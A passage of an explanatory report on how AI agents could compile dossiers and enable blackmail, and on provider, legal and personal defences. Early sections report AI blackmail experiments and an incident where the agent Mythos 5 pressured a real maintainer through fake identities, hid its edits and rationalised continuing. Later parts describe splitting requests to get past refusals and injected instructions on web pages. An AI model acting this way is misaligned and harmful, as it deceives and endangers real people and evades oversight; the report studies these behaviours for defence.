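Training on a much smaller set of examples worked as well as training on the largest of these. In the smaller set, the user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, so the model was never trained on resisting the temptation directly. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour than the models trained on similar dilemmas, which suggests it learned something more general than how to pass the blackmail test.

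Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The stories weren't about blackmail, which again suggests the lesson was fairly general.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of zero applies only to the situations they tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never attempted blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. In a later set of simulated deployments, Anthropic describes other failures, such as agents altering records or hiding a code change.

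The training addresses blackmail that a model attempts on its own. It may also make a model less likely to help a human blackmailer, but these tests don't measure that. An operator can also ask a model to describe someone's relationships, as in the Enron experiment, and then write the threat themselves.

### Pressure on a real maintainer

In July 2026, an agent put pressure on a real person without being told to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could hack into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet, and the institute had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Ordinary customers don't get models with these filters off.

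In the most serious run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged its request, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

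Like the agent that attacked Shambaugh, Mythos 5 targeted a maintainer who stood in the way of a code change. The fake accounts were meant to make the maintainer think that other people wanted the change. The incident shows that an agent can research a real person and choose a dishonest way to pressure them. This is close to blackmail, but Mythos 5 didn't threaten to reveal anything.

It was also unusual. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten runs to Mythos 5, which was tested 43 times. Most of the actions were part of the single attack on the open-source project. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within its limits, much as the blackmail experiment had closed off the honest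 options. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because the agent sometimes took unsanctioned actions even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were characters in the exercise. To find out how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack without a connection to the real internet, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far, and the researchers added evidence to Mythos 5's summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

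With a few additions, Mythos 5, when asked directly, usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it kept attacking, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

The model often justified its actions with poor arguments. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Every argument that the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, and so allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning".

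This makes the earlier result about tests harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 attempted less blackmail when it wrote that it was being tested, but Mythos 5 used the idea of a simulation as an excuse to attack. This may be because a model has a reason to behave well if it takes the exercise to be a test of its ethics, but may treat everyone it meets as a legitimate target if it takes it to be a hacking exercise. An agent investigating a private person could make the same mistake and treat that person as a fictional character.

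The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios like the original test. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. These figures count only attacks with code, not pressure on people. Newer Claude models also suspected much more often that their ethics were being tested, which may partly explain their low rates. GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain too, because it wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

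The most worrying finding for blackmail is that Mythos 5's actions differed from its answers. When a developer asks whether it is wrong to threaten someone, a model may answer correctly and still make a threat 200 steps into a difficult task.

### From dossier to payment

The evidence for each step towards a completed blackmail comes from a different setting.

| Step | Best evidence | Who was affected |
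|---|---|---|
| Find a secret on the open web | The volunteers' dossiers | Real people who had consented |
| Find a secret in private files | Carlini and colleagues' search of the Enron emails | Real people, in an old public archive |
| Recognise the secret as leverage | Anthropic's blackmail experiment | A fictional executive |
| Set a price | The data extortion of August 2025 | Real organisations, with a criminal in charge |
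| Choose to pressure someone | AISI's incident | A real maintainer, without a secret |
| Threaten a private person with a secret from the open web | Not shown | – |
| Obtain payment or obedience with that threat | Not shown | – |

None of these studies or incidents shows one agent completing every step from looking up a name to collecting a payment, and success at the separate steps doesn't guarantee success at all of them together. In the blackmail experiment, for example, the model had an obvious secret about the only person in its way. A dossier agent would have to pick a usable secret out of 12,800 words, some of them wrong, and guess whether the target's family already knew.

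An extortionist with thousands of targets needs an agent that can check secrets and write threats, because doing both by hand would take up most of the time the agent saves. Marta's former partner doesn't need this help, because he already knows what she is afraid of and whose opinion she cares about, and he can write his own threats. He may also want her to come back rather than to pay. He couldn't find her or learn about her new life by himself, and the evidence is strongest that agents can do those things.

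Researchers can't ethically threaten people to fill in the last two rows, but they could ask volunteers who have just read their own dossiers how much they would have paid to keep the worst finding private, and whether they would have gone to the police instead. The answers would be hypothetical, but they would give a first estimate of how many dossiers contain something an extortionist could use to get money from the person described.

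## What can model providers and makers of agent tools do beyond refusal?

A model usually has only one conversation on which to base a refusal, and inside an agent it may have only part of one. The model's provider also has the customer's earlier requests and the account they came from. It may therefore notice that someone is compiling a dossier even if each request looked harmless, and it can close the account.

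Telling the models to refuse did almost nothing inside Chen and colleagues' agent, which gave them one small job at a time. A simple calculation shows how much the other requests could add. Suppose a certain kind of request is $L$ times as likely to come from an account that is compiling a dossier on a private person as from any other account. If each request counts as separate evidence, then after $n$ of them

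$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times L^n$$

Suppose one account in 100,000 is compiling such a dossier, and $L$ is 2. After one request, the odds that an account is doing so are about 1 to 50,000. After ten they are about 1 to 100, and after twenty about 10 to 1 in favour. Real requests overlap, so the evidence would build up more slowly. A bigger problem is that monitoring can show that someone is compiling a dossier but often not why, because a recruiter, or Marta checking her own exposure, would send much the same twenty requests.

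### What the companies have caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group of accounts, which Anthropic believes is linked to a Chinese intelligence operation, wrote dossiers on religious leaders and members of the Chinese diaspora. Its templates covered each target's scandals and *zhuashou*, a Communist Party term for exploitable leverage. The targets ranged from Catholic cardinals to private citizens. One office, which had replaced several teams of analysts, was producing thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone later threatened the targets.

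Another operator, whom Anthropic connects to Iran, built an automated tool that used open sources to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. A Chinese operation used Claude to sort through messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, looking for Uyghurs in Syria who were short of money or separated from their families. It singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Chinese region most Uyghurs come from, because the authorities there could pressure those relatives.

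Anthropic closed the accounts in all these cases, but its safeguards had worked unevenly before then. In one case, Claude refused to write a weekly report for Chinese security officials, but after further prompting it complied and named ten private citizens for the police to "control". In another, it complied over many sessions without any intervention. The timing of a ban also matters. Anthropic caught one commercial surveillance vendor while the vendor's platform was still a pilot, and found no evidence that the vendor had used the later stages on real targets.

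OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), though that count includes scams and hacking. A provider can also learn about a campaign after refusing to help with it, as a case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. These status reports described an effort to silence critics that involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

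Neither company can count the operations it missed. Anthropic also says it chose its cases for being notable and novel, and nearly all its surveillance cases involve states or their contractors, so these cases are little evidence of how often a provider catches a harasser with one target. Marta's former partner might use an account for a single evening, with no staff or status reports to give him away.

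### When every request looks ordinary

Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers could reliably detect their method of matching accounts, because it consists of summarising posts, searching for similar profiles and ranking the candidates. Customers request such tasks every day, as when a marketing firm summarises thousands of reviews or a recruiter ranks applicants. Asking whether two profiles belong to the same person comes closer to revealing the purpose, but companies ask the same thing when they merge customer lists. Li divided the work of identifying Anthropic's interviewees into harmless-looking tasks to avoid refusals. Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on the same interviews without dividing the work this way.

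Some of Anthropic's cases support Lermen and colleagues' pessimism. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator who was building spying software, but its safeguards were less effective when the operator spread the work over smaller sessions. Claude also refused explicit profiling requests from a separate Iranian organisation, which claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 people in one year, but helped with many of its requests for surveillance software. Anthropic eventually found and banned both, so splitting up the work avoided refusals but didn't hide the accounts permanently. The bans are only weak evidence against the pessimistic view, because Anthropic can't report the operators it never found.

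Their objection is strongest for matching accounts in bulk, where no one person stands out. But an agent investigating Marta would have to use her name and employer repeatedly, as IcebergExplorer does with its targets. A provider that reviewed all of a customer's requests together would find the same private person in dozens of them.

### The cost of watching customers

To find that pattern, the provider has to store its customers' conversations and search them. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is part of compiling a dossier, and a detector flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the others. In 10 million conversations, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 dossier conversations and about 10,000 others. If employees read every flagged conversation, about eleven in twelve would be from innocent customers.

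Many of those conversations would be sensitive. If Marta asked an assistant what a stalker could find out about her, the detector would probably flag her. The logs of a real dossier job also contain the dossier, so the provider stores private details about someone who never agreed to its terms. If the provider deletes logs quickly, thieves or governments could take less, but the provider can't connect requests made a month apart.

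### Checking who the customer is

A banned customer can open another account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that came back after an earlier disruption. If providers verified the identity of customers who want to research people in bulk, bans would be harder to evade and the police would have a name to start from. Providers could also give licensed investigators and newsrooms access that they deny to anonymous users.

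The same companies' experience suggests how such checks would fail. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who used VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from, to get around OpenAI's ban on access from China. Scammers used OpenAI's models to make a fake New York State Bar Association membership card before OpenAI banned them. Criminals can also take over an account that has already passed the checks. Anthropic found a gang using an AI access key stolen from one company to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

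Identity checks would do least to stop Marta's former partner, who has genuine ID and may have no history of misuse. They might also deter Marta, who would have to give her legal name to another company before she could find out how much of her personal information was exposed.

### Filters and limits in the tools

An agent searches the web through a search tool, so the tool's maker can restrict what the agent finds no matter which model it uses. The most direct measure is to leave people-search sites out of the results. xAI evidently hadn't done this effectively for Grok when Futurism tested it in 2025, since Grok cited a data broker for some of the addresses it returned.

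It is harder to tell what other products do. If an assistant declines to give an address, its search tool may have left out the page, or the model may have read the page and withheld the address. The difference matters because other people build agents on the same search tool. A filter in the tool would still protect Marta from those agents, while the assistant's refusal might not. A useful test would record both what the search tool returned and what the assistant answered.

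The AI features built into social media look no better protected. Chen and colleagues reviewed ten large platforms that have them and found that half explicitly use people's posts as material for the AI. AI tools often kept showing profiles of people, some with phone numbers, after those people had deleted the original posts. The researchers reported the problems to the platforms. Two asked for details, and only one indicated that it intended to act.

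A search tool could also remove home addresses and phone numbers from pages before the model reads them. This would remove much of what doxxers publish, since these were the most common details in Snyder and colleagues' dox files. It would also hide numbers that people have good reason to look up, such as that of a plumber who works from home. It would do little for Marta, because the bank's newsletter, the race results and the photo of the church tower don't state her new address and would all pass the filter.

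Limiting repeated searches about one private person, say Marta, is difficult because the tool has to identify which searches are about her. It can count searches that contain her name, but it would miss a search for tram stops near a stadium, which may do more to locate her. A limit on a common name would also block people looking for somebody else. To apply the limit well, the tool's maker would need to solve entity resolution (working out which searches refer to the same person) and keep a record of whom each customer looks up.

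Makers of open agent frameworks can't control what people do with their software, but they do choose its default behavior. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to keep the operator's personal data from leaking. The people the agent wrote about had no comparable protection. The agent's character file included an instruction not to leak private information, but a programmer commenting on Shambaugh's post called a text-only safeguard "a suggestion box". He was promoting his own software, in which an agent can draft a post but can't publish it until a person approves.

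That default might have stopped the attack on Shambaugh if the operator had read the draft. But the operator had told the agent to reply to people without asking, and may well have turned approval off. Safer defaults mainly help with careless operators who leave the settings alone. They also do little to stop dossiers, because an agent can compile one without publishing anything.

Researchers can also keep their tools private. Lermen and colleagues published neither their agent nor its exact prompts. This makes the agent harder to copy, but the doxxers on Soyjak.party didn't need it, because they built their tools from existing models and search services.

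### Tracing an agent to its operator

When an agent harasses someone, the victim has the messages but doesn't know whose account is behind them. The provider could look up the account's owner if it knew which of its many sessions produced the messages. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose using a canary, a marker placed in something the agent will read, to link the messages to the account.

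1. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts the marker in a reply to the agent or on a page it is likely to visit.
2. The authority notes when the agent read the marker, and sends the marker and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
3. The providers search their own logs for sessions that contained the marker.
4. A provider that finds a match can warn or suspend the account's owner, or give the authority the details through a legal process.

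A made-up reference code is enough to trace an operator who isn't trying to hide, and such codes worked almost perfectly in Chocron and colleagues' tests. An operator who expects to be traced could destroy the code by having software reword incoming text before it reaches the model. For these operators, the researchers use markers based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or a habit of speech. Each of these is common, but a particular combination may be uncommon.

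In one experiment, researchers secretly drew three, five or nine writing patterns from a list of 30 for each conversation. There are 142,506 ways to choose five patterns from 30. The provider looks for conversations that contain at least a set number of the chosen patterns. Suppose each pattern appears in one in ten ordinary conversations, independently of the others, and 10,000 conversations fall within the time window. If the provider requires all five patterns, it will wrongly match 0.1 conversations on average. If it requires at least four, it will wrongly match about 4.6, so someone would have to investigate further before accusing anyone.

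Under the four-out-of-five rule, an operator can escape by removing two of the five chosen patterns, but doesn't know which five the authority chose and so must remove 27 of the 30 to be certain of escaping. Chocron and colleagues choose patterns that carry information the agent needs, so removing that many would leave it unable to do its job properly. They report that these markers held up against attempts to evade them.

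The method suits harassment better than profiling, because an agent that keeps sending someone abuse can be expected to read the replies. An agent compiling a dossier on Marta only reads pages about her, and she would have no reason to contact an authority until something happened, when it would be too late to mark the pages.

Tracing may also lead to the wrong person. If an operator uses a stolen access key, the account belongs to another victim. The same procedure could also identify a reporter whose agent was investigating a government. Chocron and colleagues propose that providers authenticate every request and keep records for audit, but they assume that providers process only requests with a legitimate basis. That assumption may not hold when the requesting authority is the government under investigation.

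### Operators who use several providers

Shambaugh's attacker ran on models from several companies, which wasn't unusual. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes an apparent surveillance operation that used, or tried to use, models from OpenAI and another American company. By October 2025, OpenAI was increasingly finding operators who combined models.

Splitting the work between providers hurts monitoring more than tracing. If one company's model collects facts about Marta and another's writes the threats, neither provider sees the whole operation. Tracing needs only one provider to find the marker, although a set of five patterns could be split between the two, leaving neither with enough for a match.

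Providers can fill some of the gaps by sharing what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI both had customers who targeted the same Chinese dissident's account on X. Anthropic's customers monitored the account, and OpenAI's asked its model to write insults to post at it, but the model refused. Neither company says the two groups were connected, but comparing records could help show whether they were. Sharing would also make mistakes more harmful, since a customer whom one company wrongly flagged might lose access to several.

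### Models that no provider runs

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, no provider has an account to close or logs to check, so Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their method. They include open-weight models that people rent from hosting companies, because those companies keep accounts and logs. Whether the method applies therefore depends on who runs the model, and many people would rather rent one than buy the hardware.

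States can afford to run their own models. According to Anthropic, a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform can write a dossier on any phone number without requiring its user to provide a court order. Anthropic's ban on the consultant interrupted the design work but didn't affect the finished platform, which runs on local models. OpenAI found that the Chinese campaign against critics also relied partly on locally run models, especially Chinese ones.

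An operator may not lose much capability by switching to an open-weight model. In Anthropic's targeting test, the open-weight Kimi K3 fell behind the leading models only on the hard tasks. Marta's former partner could run an open-weight model at home without any AI company knowing. The model would still have to send its searches to someone else's search engine, and it could find only what Marta's bank, running club and sister had left online.

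## How can the supply of personal data be reduced?

An agent can use only what somebody has published, sold or stolen. If Marta's address disappears from the web, no human investigator or agent can find it there, including an agent running on her former partner's own computer.

Chen and colleagues identify six root causes that make people easy to profile. The table shows how each could affect Marta and what would reduce it. Chen and colleagues suggest several of these measures, but not broker deletion or limits on bulk collection, though both fit the same scheme.

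| Root cause | Meaning | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Copies outlive the original | An archive keeps the bank's newsletter after the bank deletes it | Erasing copies as well as originals |
| Linkability | Searchers can connect records from different places | A people-search site lists Marta's phone number beside her address | Deletion by data brokers, separate usernames |
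| Readability | Software can extract details that people overlook | A photo file records where her sister took the picture | Removing hidden data from files |
| Identifiability | A few details single out one person | The race results give her full name | Initials instead of names |
| Inferability | Ordinary remarks reveal unstated facts | She jokes about the number 9 tram | Rewriting posts, hiding old ones |
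| Composability | Harmless facts reveal more together | The newsletter and her interview suggest her commute | Removing one of the facts, limiting bulk collection |

### One request to every data broker

A 2018 law let Californians tell companies to delete their data, but they had to approach each broker separately, and few did. About a quarter of the roughly 570 registered brokers said they hadn't received a single deletion request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*. The state's Delete Act of 2023 created one form that reaches all of them, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator, explains how it works in *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026).

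1. A user proves that they live in California, then enters details such as a name, email address and phone number.
2. DROP converts these into hashes, which are scrambled codes. The same phone number always produces the same code, so two parties can compare codes without exchanging the number.
3. Brokers download the codes, hash their own records in the same way and look for matches.
4. A broker that finds a match has 45 days to delete everything it holds on that person, apart from exempt data. It must also delete anything it collects about them later.

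DROP opened on 1 January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. About 550,000 people had signed up by early October, up from 325,000 in July, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). That is about 1.6% of Californians who use the internet, based on a board member's estimate of 35 million quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site.

CalPrivacy reports that 99% of users had their data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100 brokers. These figures don't measure how much data remains. If 300 brokers held a file on someone and 100 deleted it, that person would count toward the 70% even though 200 brokers still had a file.

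Some of the remaining files are legal because the Delete Act exempts publicly available information, such as data from public records. People-search sites copy such records, so the exemption may protect the listings a stalker would want. A broker may also fail to find Marta's file if she enters only her new phone number and the broker has only her old one. If her details match several people, the broker may keep the data but can't sell or share it.

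A California data broker that ignores a deletion request owes $200 per person per day, so ignoring 10,000 requests for a month would cost $60 million. Actual fines have been much smaller. One Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. That equals 182 days at California's $200 daily penalty for late registration. Another broker, LocateSmarter, had demanded part of people's Social Security numbers before letting them opt out of the sale of their data, according to the California Governor's Office's *ICYMI* (2026). Neither case shows what happens to a registered broker that ignores DROP. Compulsory independent audits, which might catch such a broker, don't begin until 2028.

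California is also closing a gap in its older law, which lets ordinary businesses refuse to delete data they bought from somebody else. This exception ends in January 2027 (CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights*, 2026). But the governor vetoed a ban on selling sensitive data, including people's locations, calling it "a step too far" (Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*). The state therefore relies mostly on residents to request deletion themselves, which most haven't done.

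### How much do removal services remove?

People outside California can pay a company to send removal requests for them. In 2024, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested seven such services on 32 volunteers and 13 people-search sites over four months. The services removed 35% of the volunteers' profiles, while opting out by hand removed 70% within a week, according to Slashdot's *Paying To Be Removed From People-Search is 'Largely Ineffective,' Says Study* (2024). The two best services removed 65% and 68%, so a good one can nearly match manual opt-outs and save people the work.

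A later study, *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (2025), found that services removed an average of 48.2% of the records they had identified for each user. This figure excludes records the services never found, so the share of all records removed was probably lower. Some of the identified records seemed to belong to other people with similar details, so services may be deleting strangers' listings and counting them as successes.

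Different services also covered different brokers. On average, two services shared 21% of the brokers that at least one of them covered, so two services with 100 brokers each would share about 35. Paying for a second service could therefore help, but services that covered more brokers also tended to ask for more personal information.

Even 70% is much less protection than it sounds, because an agent needs only one surviving copy of an address. If $n$ sites list the address and each listing has the same independent chance $q$ of removal, then

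$$P(\text{no listing left}) = q^n$$

With 13 sites and a 70% chance of removal from each, the address disappears from all of them about 1% of the time. For an even chance of removing every copy, $q$ would have to be about 95%. Real removals aren't independent, since some sites may ignore every request, but the test results fit the calculation. After four months, Consumer Reports still found each volunteer's information on some of the 13 sites.

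Removing personal data from only some sites probably protects people better from human searchers than from agents. A person who finds nothing on the first three sites may give up, but an agent can check the other ten for a few cents.

### Laws that protect officials' addresses

In 2020, a disgruntled lawyer used people-search sites to find a federal judge's home in New Jersey, where he killed her son and shot her husband. New Jersey responded with Daniel's Law, which lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their immediate families tell a business to stop disclosing their home addresses and unpublished phone numbers. The business has ten days to comply, according to Mondaq, a legal news service.

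Data brokers argue that the law violates the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech, because it restricts speech according to its content. An address is a fact, and often a public one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), which supports the law, urged a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, to recognise that a data protection law can be constitutional. According to *Petition and Order to Certify Questions of State Law* (Bibas, 2025), the brokers and other defendants concede that the law serves a compelling purpose, so the dispute is mostly about whether it restricts more speech than it needs to. For example, a reporter might need an address to show that a police chief lives hours away from the city he serves.

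The Third Circuit first asked New Jersey's highest court what a business must know or intend before it is liable under Daniel's Law. Clark Hill's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel's Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement* (2026) reports the court's answer, given in August 2026, that the law doesn't require any particular state of mind. A company that overlooked a request could therefore be liable. That makes the law easier to enforce but harder to defend as a narrow restriction on speech.

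In October 2026, another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, struck down West Virginia's version. Smalley (2026), in *Court strikes down West Virginia law*, reports that the judges objected to how broadly it restricted speech and how many circumstances would make brokers liable. Officials could sue a company without first asking it to remove their data. New Jersey's law shares one weakness, the lack of a knowledge requirement, but it makes officials ask first, so a broker can hardly claim that it had no warning. A federal trial court upheld New Jersey's law in April, even against a political fundraising firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026). The Third Circuit had not yet ruled when Smalley wrote.

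Marta works in a bank, so Daniel's Law wouldn't cover her. Many American states do run address confidentiality programmes, which give survivors of domestic violence a substitute address for public records. These keep a new address out of those records, but they can't stop a running club from publishing where Marta spends her Tuesday evenings.

### European data protection law

The European Union gives everyone some of the protection that American states reserve for officials. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, an organisation needs a legal ground to collect or use information about a person, even if that information is already public. A company that wanted to sell Marta's address to anyone who typed in her name would probably have to show that her interests didn't outweigh its own. She could also object or ask the company to erase her data, and it would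 normally have a month to respond. But she would have to write to each company separately, as Californians did before DROP.

Chen and colleagues argue that the GDPR and California's privacy law still focus on explicit identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, and so miss what an agent can infer. This seems too strong a claim about the GDPR, which defines personal data as any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. That would include a guess about Marta's tram stop. In practice, though, she can't ask anyone to erase the guess before an agent makes it, and afterwards she may not know who has it.

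The GDPR also exempts individuals who use data for purely personal or household purposes. The CJEU has read this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), which concerned an earlier law with the same exemption, the court refused to apply it to a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a public website. So Marta's former partner couldn't rely on the exemption if he published a dossier. If he kept the dossier to himself, he might try to claim the exemption, but a court could well decide that stalking isn't a household activity.

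### What websites and publishers can change

Websites can slow mass deanonymization by limiting how many pages a visitor may open, blocking visitors that behave like scrapers, and restricting bulk downloads of users' posts. If a site let each visitor open 1,000 profiles a day, one visitor would need about 89 days to copy the roughly 89,000 Hacker News profiles that Lermen and colleagues searched, though an operator with many accounts could do it faster.

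The same limit would hardly affect a search for one person. Chen and colleagues' agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, drew its facts from an average of 13 web addresses per person. Even if it opened several times as many pages, they would be spread across different sites, so each site would get only a few visits. Stricter blocking might catch the agent, but it would also stop Marta from using an agent to check her own exposure. Nobody seems to have published a test of how much these limits reduce profiling.

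Sites can also let users hide old posts and comments from their profile pages, as Reddit does. This makes it harder to read someone's whole history at once, which the profiling systems relied on, but the posts remain visible in the forums where they appeared.

Employers, schools and clubs have more control over what an agent can learn, because they decide what to publish in the first place. Chen and colleagues suggest three changes:

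- Remove metadata, the hidden details stored in a file, before publishing it. One version of their agent collected 49 images and 49 PDFs. Seven of the images still contained metadata, including the camera model and sometimes the location, and 15 PDFs revealed their author and the software that produced them.
- Don't link someone's profiles on different sites without their permission. Personal pages often link to several other accounts, so an agent that finds one can follow the links to the rest.
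- Leave out full names where readers don't need them. An award announcement could use initials, for example.

A website can remove metadata easily and automatically. But judging by the count, most images had already lost theirs, and removing it wouldn't hide the church tower in the photo of Marta's balcony. Leaving out names would protect her more. The running club could publish results under initials, and its members would still recognise their own times. A university has a better reason to print a scholarship winner's name if it wants to honour the winner.

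Removing a single page can also do more to prevent an inference than to hide a listed address. Suppose two people-search sites each list Marta's address, and each listing has an even chance of removal. There is a 75% chance that at least one listing survives, which is enough to reveal her address. Inferring her commute required both the newsletter and the interview, along with a tram map and opening hours that nobody would remove. If the newsletter and the interview each have an even chance of removal, there is only a 25% chance that both survive. Removal helps less if an agent can infer her commute another way, for instance by finding her neighbourhood from the church tower.

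### What people can do themselves

Barnett writes that people in the United States have to protect themselves because the country has little comprehensive privacy law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's guide has one part on prevention and another on what to do during an attack, and Barnett advises reading both well in advance. Indicator (2026), a publication about digital deception, notes that the guide also recommends OSINT as a defence and covers breach data, public records and reverse image searches.

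An agent can do this search more thoroughly. When Chen and colleagues showed 30 volunteers what their agent had found, the volunteers learned which habits exposed them. They could then stop posting on the riskiest sites and remove links between their accounts. Yet all of them said the information was out of their control, even though the researchers helped some of them get pages erased. Most people would have to write erasure requests without help.

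Agents may take over some of this work. Indicator describes a free, open-source add-on that lets an AI agent file removal requests with people-search sites and brokers. It doesn't report any tests, so it's unclear whether the add-on works better than the paid services. The add-on could save users many hours of filling in forms. But some forms ask for sensitive information, as LocateSmarter's did, and an agent might mistakenly give a broker new details.

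**Rewriting posts** can make it harder to infer personal facts from them. Staab and colleagues had shown how much models can infer from ordinary text, and *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024) uses the same ability as a defence. One model infers personal facts about the author and identifies the clues it used. Another rewrites the text to remove or blur those clues, and the two repeat the process. Staab and colleagues found that this protected authors better than commercial software that blanks out names and places, and kept the text more useful.

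Software that detects only names would leave Marta's joke about the tram unchanged. A rewriting model might change it to a complaint about crowded transport at weekends. The result is safer but less funny, and a forum where everyone did this would lose much of the detail that makes personal advice worth reading. Rewriting also works only on text that Marta controls and hasn't published. And a model given only her post can't take into account that the bank has already named her branch.

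**Planted text** is meant to disrupt the agent itself. Chen and colleagues used their own agent with four models to test an instruction on a personal page telling the agent to ignore its original task, false information about the page's owner, and the two together. The text never worked in ten of the 12 combinations of model and defence. In the other two, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it worked 0.23% of the time, counting garbled output as well as false facts that the agent accepted.

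Paleka and colleagues tested only one set of planted texts, so somebody may write better ones. But their agent checks repeatedly, which gives it several chances to discard the planted text. AI companies also train models to ignore instructions hidden in web pages, because criminals use them to hijack other people's agents. As that training improves, this defence becomes weaker. An employer or an old friend may also believe the false information. In the test, it also revealed that the volunteer was trying to hide something.

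### Data that nobody can take back

Deletion laws bind companies that a regulator can find, but they do nothing about breached data, which the doxxing tools on Soyjak.party already use. Marta's stolen phone number no longer reaches her, but it may still connect her to an old account or address. Her date of birth and her relatives' names would be useful to a searcher for the rest of her life. Old breaches therefore become more useful as agents get better at combining fragments, even if no new data leak.

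Relatives and employers also keep publishing personal data. DROP makes brokers delete new data about someone who has signed up, but no such rule applies to Marta's sister or the bank where Marta works. Marta would have to ask them to take down the existing pages and not post new ones, and she may have to explain why. Her sister would probably agree at once. Explaining the request to the bank would mean telling her employer about the man she left, and copies of its newsletter might survive anyway.

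## What can platforms and the law do once a dossier is used?

Suppose Marta's former partner posts her dossier on a large social network. She can ask the network to remove it and go to the police. The network will ask whether the details are private, and the police will ask what he intended. Both questions are hard to answer when he took every fact from public web pages.

### What the platforms forbid

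Most large services ban doxxing but define it differently. X's *Private Content* and Meta's *Privacy Violations* set out the rules of two of the biggest social media companies. Kick's *Doxxing explainer* covers a live-streaming site, and GitHub has a policy for programmers who share code there.

| Service | Examples of protected information | What can change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| X | Home addresses, coordinates, identity documents | Why the person posted it: X acts against abuse but may allow a post that helps in a crisis |
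| Meta | Financial, residential and medical details, and private information from illegal sources | Whether news coverage, court filings or press releases have already made it public |
| GitHub | Private email addresses, phone numbers, physical addresses, voter and medical information | The context, such as intimidation |
| Kick | Anything that could identify someone, including a name or work address | Whether the person posted it without permission and meant to cause harm |

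These rules work well for a home address but poorly for Marta's tram stop, because the stop is a public place. A man who wants to confront her could still use it as easily as her address. GitHub's list would also have done little to protect Scott Shambaugh, since the agent that attacked him wrote mostly about his public work.

Facebook used to let people post a home address if it was "publicly available", meaning at least five news sources had published it, according to MSPoweruser's *Meta to end sharing of “publicly available” private home addresses*. Meta asked its Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews its content decisions, whether this was right. Meta explained in *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on Sharing Residential Information* that addresses can help journalists and activists but can also endanger people. In *Sharing private residential information*, the board recommended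 ending the exception, and Meta agreed.

The change protects Marta's address but may not protect information about her debt, because the debt appears in an old court notice and Meta may still allow private information that became public through a court filing.

A blackmailer can break a platform's rules before publishing anything. An older version of X's rules, preserved in a U.S. Supreme Court filing, also bans threats to expose private information, as well as offers that encourage others to expose it. X can enforce the ban on threats only if the threat arrives on X and the target reports it.

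### How fast a post comes down

X's *How to protect your personal information* advises people to ask a friend to delete anything private the friend has posted, and to report posts that break the rules. So the target usually has to find the post and start the process.

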